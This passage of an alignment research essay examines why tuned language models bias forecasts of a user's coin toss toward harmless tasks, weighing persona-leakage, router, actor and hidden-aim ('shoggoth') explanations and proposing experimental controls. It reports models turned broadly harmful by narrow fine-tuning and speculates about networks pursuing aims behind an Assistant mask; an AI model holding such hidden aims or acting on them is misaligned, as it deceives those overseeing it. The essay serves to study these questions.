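The lean toward the harmless outcome appeared with and without chat formatting, so the special markers around a user's message do not cause it. Nguyen tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models after each stage of training to find out when it arises. In the Instruct version, the probability of the harmless outcome was about 55% in the base model and after supervised tuning, then rose to about 70% after DPO. The Think version went through the same kinds of stages and never developed the lean. Its DPO data compared the reasoning of a strong model with that of a weak one, whereas the Instruct data compared chat replies. The lean is therefore more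 likely to come from preferences about how an assistant behaves than from DPO itself, although the evidence covers only two training runs.

Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice. Like training on the insecure code discussed earlier, this makes a model's replies harmful on unrelated subjects too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the medical training removed the lean toward the harmless outcome, while the sports and financial training reversed it, lowering that outcome's probability to about 42%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the sports and financial training lowered the probability of the harmless outcome from 81% to about 55%.

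These results make it less likely that the models had simply learned what users ask for. The users in the fine-tuning data made ordinary requests, and the training adjusted only the replies, so it gave the models no reason to think users had become more interested in poison. Nguyen also argues that safety training contains many harmful requests and so should make a model expect more of them. This argument is weaker, because harmless requests probably outnumber harmful ones in tuning data as a whole. A forecaster could still have learned from the bad advice to expect conversations in which things go wrong.

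### Where the preference might lie

Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model, which holds that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency, which they define roughly as having preferences about the future and acting to realise them. They compare several views on this question, with different implications for the coin toss.

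On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine, and any aims belong to the characters it simulates. The strict form of this view predicts an even split, because the user is a separate character reporting a fair toss. The experiment contradicts that prediction. A looser form allows post-training to make small changes to the engine, such as adding a content filter. Marks and colleagues note that this form can explain the lean as "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits gain weight in everything the model writes.

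The "router" view adds a mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that is trained to keep users engaged and changes persona whenever the user seems bored. The system as a whole then pursues engagement even if none of its personas do. If training had shaped a router to keep conversations harmless, it could produce the coin result by choosing among plausible users. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple and to have a goal that can be predicted from the training. If so, the lean should weaken or disappear when both tasks are harmless.

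There could also be an actor, a second human-like persona that plays the Assistant. A faithful actor sets its own aims aside, so it should write the user's toss as fair. An unfaithful actor could bias the toss toward its own aims, but this would produce the observed bias only if the actor shared the Assistant's preferences, at least on these tasks.

On the most suspicious view, the network has aims of its own and the Assistant is a mask. The network is usually depicted as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien. Alien aims alone would give no reason to expect a preference for dice problems over poisoning. Marks and colleagues suggest that, to explain this result, proponents of the view must also assume that the network has internalised preferences that mirror the Assistant's.

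They also offer a "narrative" explanation, in which the model has learned to predict situations that generally turn out as the Assistant would like. A novelist who always writes happy endings produces a similar bias, even though the characters don't control the plot.

Marks and colleagues conclude that the coin toss counts against the extreme view that tuned models are pure predictors, but they don't think their observations help much in distinguishing the remaining views. They expect most agency to come from personas for other reasons. A network must already model how different kinds of agents pursue goals in order to simulate people, and training can probably adapt this ability more easily than build a new one. Their main counterexample is reinforcement learning in games, where networks that started from random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples.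 Agency can therefore arise without a persona, and they expect much longer post-training to create more opportunities for this to happen.

A commenter on their post argued that the distinction between the network and the Assistant breaks down as reinforcement learning continues. In the commenter's view, something descended from the Assistant remains, but it gradually stops resembling any character in the pre-training text. Nguyen sees a similar ambiguity in the coin results, which could come from a character whose influence has spread or from preferences built into the predictor itself.

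### Tuned models outside chats

If a tuned network had aims of its own, they might show when no one is talking to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues find that tuned models usually continue text outside Assistant conversations much as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it appeared to treat the request as part of a data file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. Even inside a chat, Claude Opus 4.5 responded to a message containing only the word "prompt" in curly brackets by writing the rest of a Python script, as if the message were part of the code.

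Marks and colleagues count this behaviour against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since they usually see no more sign of coherent goals outside chats than they would in a base model. But a file about cats contains little that a model could have preferences about. The coin prompt and the anthrax instructions mentioned earlier both involve outcomes the Assistant would object to, and the tuned model departed from plain prediction on both. The lack of visible goals on neutral text is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. The losses that Li and colleagues measured also show that a model can resemble a base model without predicting as well.

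Informal tests in *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, an essay on how models treat the Assistant persona, suggest that models differ in how they continue users' messages. Qwen 3 32B could continue a message in broken English and keep most of its quirks. When a user's message began describing plans for a bomb, Qwen continued the dangerous content far more readily than it would in a reply, although it recast the plan as curiosity about the theory. It also slipped into its own reasoning style, using words like "Hmm" and "Okay". Gemma 4 31B often either repeated one word endlessly or abruptly answered as the Assistant.

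The essay suggests that the coin result could be an "agentic spillover", in which the Assistant's interests affect text in other voices. Gemma's repetition looks more like a sign that the model can no longer forecast anyone but the Assistant. An evaluator who found a biased forecast in such a model would first have to check whether it could still forecast users at all.

### Narrow output as certainty about the speaker

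The persona selection model can also explain near-identical answers without assuming that the tuned model has a goal. On this account, the tuned model still forecasts text, but it assigns nearly all its probability to one kind of writer. Suppose four equally common kinds of writer each name a different favourite season 97% of the time. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind is writing should give each season 25%, while one who knows should give a single season 97%, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 0.24.

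If $W$ is the identity of the speaker and $Y$ is the answer, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;W) + H(Y \mid W)$$

The first term, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that knowing the speaker would remove. The second is the uncertainty that would remain because each speaker's answers vary. If every writer chose random digits evenly, knowing the writer would leave the entropy at 3.3 bits. So when the Think version of Olmo 3 gives the digit 3 a probability of 69%, the persona account needs the further assumption that this particular Assistant favours 3.

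Fortier and colleagues' experiment fits the account well, since a helpful opening phrase was enough to make a base model's metaphors nearly uniform. Asvin and Lindsey (2026) provide broader support in *From Simulation to Enaction*, where they measured the entropy of each next-token distribution. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text, which is equivalent to an even choice among about six tokens. In five tuned models, entropy was lower in the Assistant's turns than in the user's, so post-training had not made the models equally certain about all text.

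Other results in the same study are harder to explain with a simple persona account. When five tuned models read one another's answers to the same questions, all formatted as the Assistant's replies, each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The same pattern appeared when every model played a pirate or a scientist. Asvin and Lindsey take this as evidence that tuned models at least implicitly recognise their own text and are moving from simulating the Assistant toward "enaction", in which a model treats its outputs as actions that shape its future inputs.

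A forecaster could show the same pattern if it distinguished one company's assistant from another's. It would predict what comes next more confidently after text in Llama's style, which is strong evidence that the Llama assistant is speaking, than after text in another model's style. The tuned version's text was not distinctively predictable to the Llama base model, perhaps because the base model had never learned the Llama assistant's character.

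The tuned Llama model also settled on a topic before writing its first word. When asked 50 times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, it named fewer different foods than the base model did, and the same happened for sports, philosophers and five other categories. When the researchers began the tuned model's answer with a topic they had chosen, the entropy of the rest of the answer was higher than when the prompt had asked for that topic. In the base model it was lower, as if the opening had only narrowed the possibilities.

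Replacing the model's stored information about the user's message with information from a different prompt could make the model wrongly report that someone else had begun its answer. This shows that the model encoded the topic before the answer began and could compare that topic with the answer's text. The encoded topic may be a plan, but a model forecasting a very predictable speaker would also encode the topic it expected.

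### Whether any result could count against the persona account

One commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that most of their evidence would have seemed to support their view equally well if the results had been the opposite. If the models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, the commenter argued, Marks and colleagues could have said that most such code comes from well-meaning people who know little about security.

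An author replied that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them gave everyone full access to a file when nobody had requested it. The author also cited models that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if they were living in the 19th century, including by claiming that the United States had 38 states. The commenter agreed that the opposite result would be hard to explain, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

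Supporters of simulator theory, the older idea behind the persona selection model, regard the same experiments as strong confirmation, partly because the researchers had not set out to test the theory and were surprised by what they found. Before the insecure-code results, one supporter had also made a real but loose prediction that rewarding a model for a human vice could bring out wider misbehaviour. The experiments are good evidence that training on a narrow trait can shift a whole character, but much weaker evidence that the character explains everything the model does. Some supporters treat the narrowing of output as a separate effect of reinforcement learning.

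The objection is stronger where the account explains failures. When a model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is too limited to portray a competent Assistant. When a model gives contradictory answers about whether 3 + 5 is 8, they suggest that it is trying to combine conflicting beliefs about the character. The account explains the coin toss as leakage. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory that allows all of them rules out very little.

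This flexibility limits what the result can show. Suppose the observed lean had a 2% chance under strict simulation, and a 50% chance under both the leakage view and the view that the network has its own aims. The result would then favour leakage over strict simulation by 25 to 1, but it wouldn't favour leakage over the view that the network has its own aims.

The simulator account of narrow output can be tested once the speaker is defined independently of the model. If the Assistant is the character that human demonstrators portrayed, an accurate forecaster's output should be as varied as new human demonstrations. A supporter could instead define the Assistant as whatever character the finished model portrays, but then the model would forecast its speaker perfectly by definition, and no measurement could count against the account.

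### Proposed controls

The simplest of the tests proposed below would repeat the coin toss with pairs of harmless tasks, where the Assistant prefers one task to the other. If its forecasts no longer leaned toward the preferred task, a filter on harmful text would explain the original result better than a general preference among tasks.

Another version of the experiment, which Nguyen leaves to future work, would put the coin toss in a third-person story with no AI in it. For example, the coin could decide which of two jobs a clerk gives to a colleague. If the model gave one side of the coin a higher probability in that story, the bias could not come from an Assistant that expected to do the job itself.

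An evaluator could also give the model a persona with different preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) lists a contrarian persona whose least preferred tasks include giving three tips for staying organised and whose favourites include writing a fantasy passage. The paper's "slacker" persona would be less useful with the original tasks because, like the default Assistant, it least prefers harmful requests. The evaluator would first have to find two tasks on which the contrarian and the default Assistant disagree.

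The natural predictions differ as follows:

| View | Toss in a story without an AI | Toss in a chat with the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| The network only simulates | Even | Even |
| The current character's traits leak into the user's text | Even | Leans toward the contrarian's choice |
| All text drifts toward what the default Assistant prefers | Leans toward the default Assistant's choice | Leans toward the default Assistant's choice |
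| The network has its own aims about the work it does | Even | Leans toward the default Assistant's choice |

Supporters of each view could adjust these predictions to fit the results, so they would need to commit to them beforehand. For example, a network might have aims about the stories it writes, or a contrarian prompt might change the network's own aims. Experimenters should also run every test on the base model, in case the new wording makes one outcome more likely in ordinary text.

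Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless outcome a probability of 83% with a fair coin. Telling the model that the coin is biased would measure how strong this preference is relative to evidence. If the preference adds a fixed amount to the log odds, a coin that lands on the harmful side 83% of the time should bring the forecast back to 50%. If the forecast stayed near 83% whatever odds the user stated, the model would not be using the evidence about the coin.
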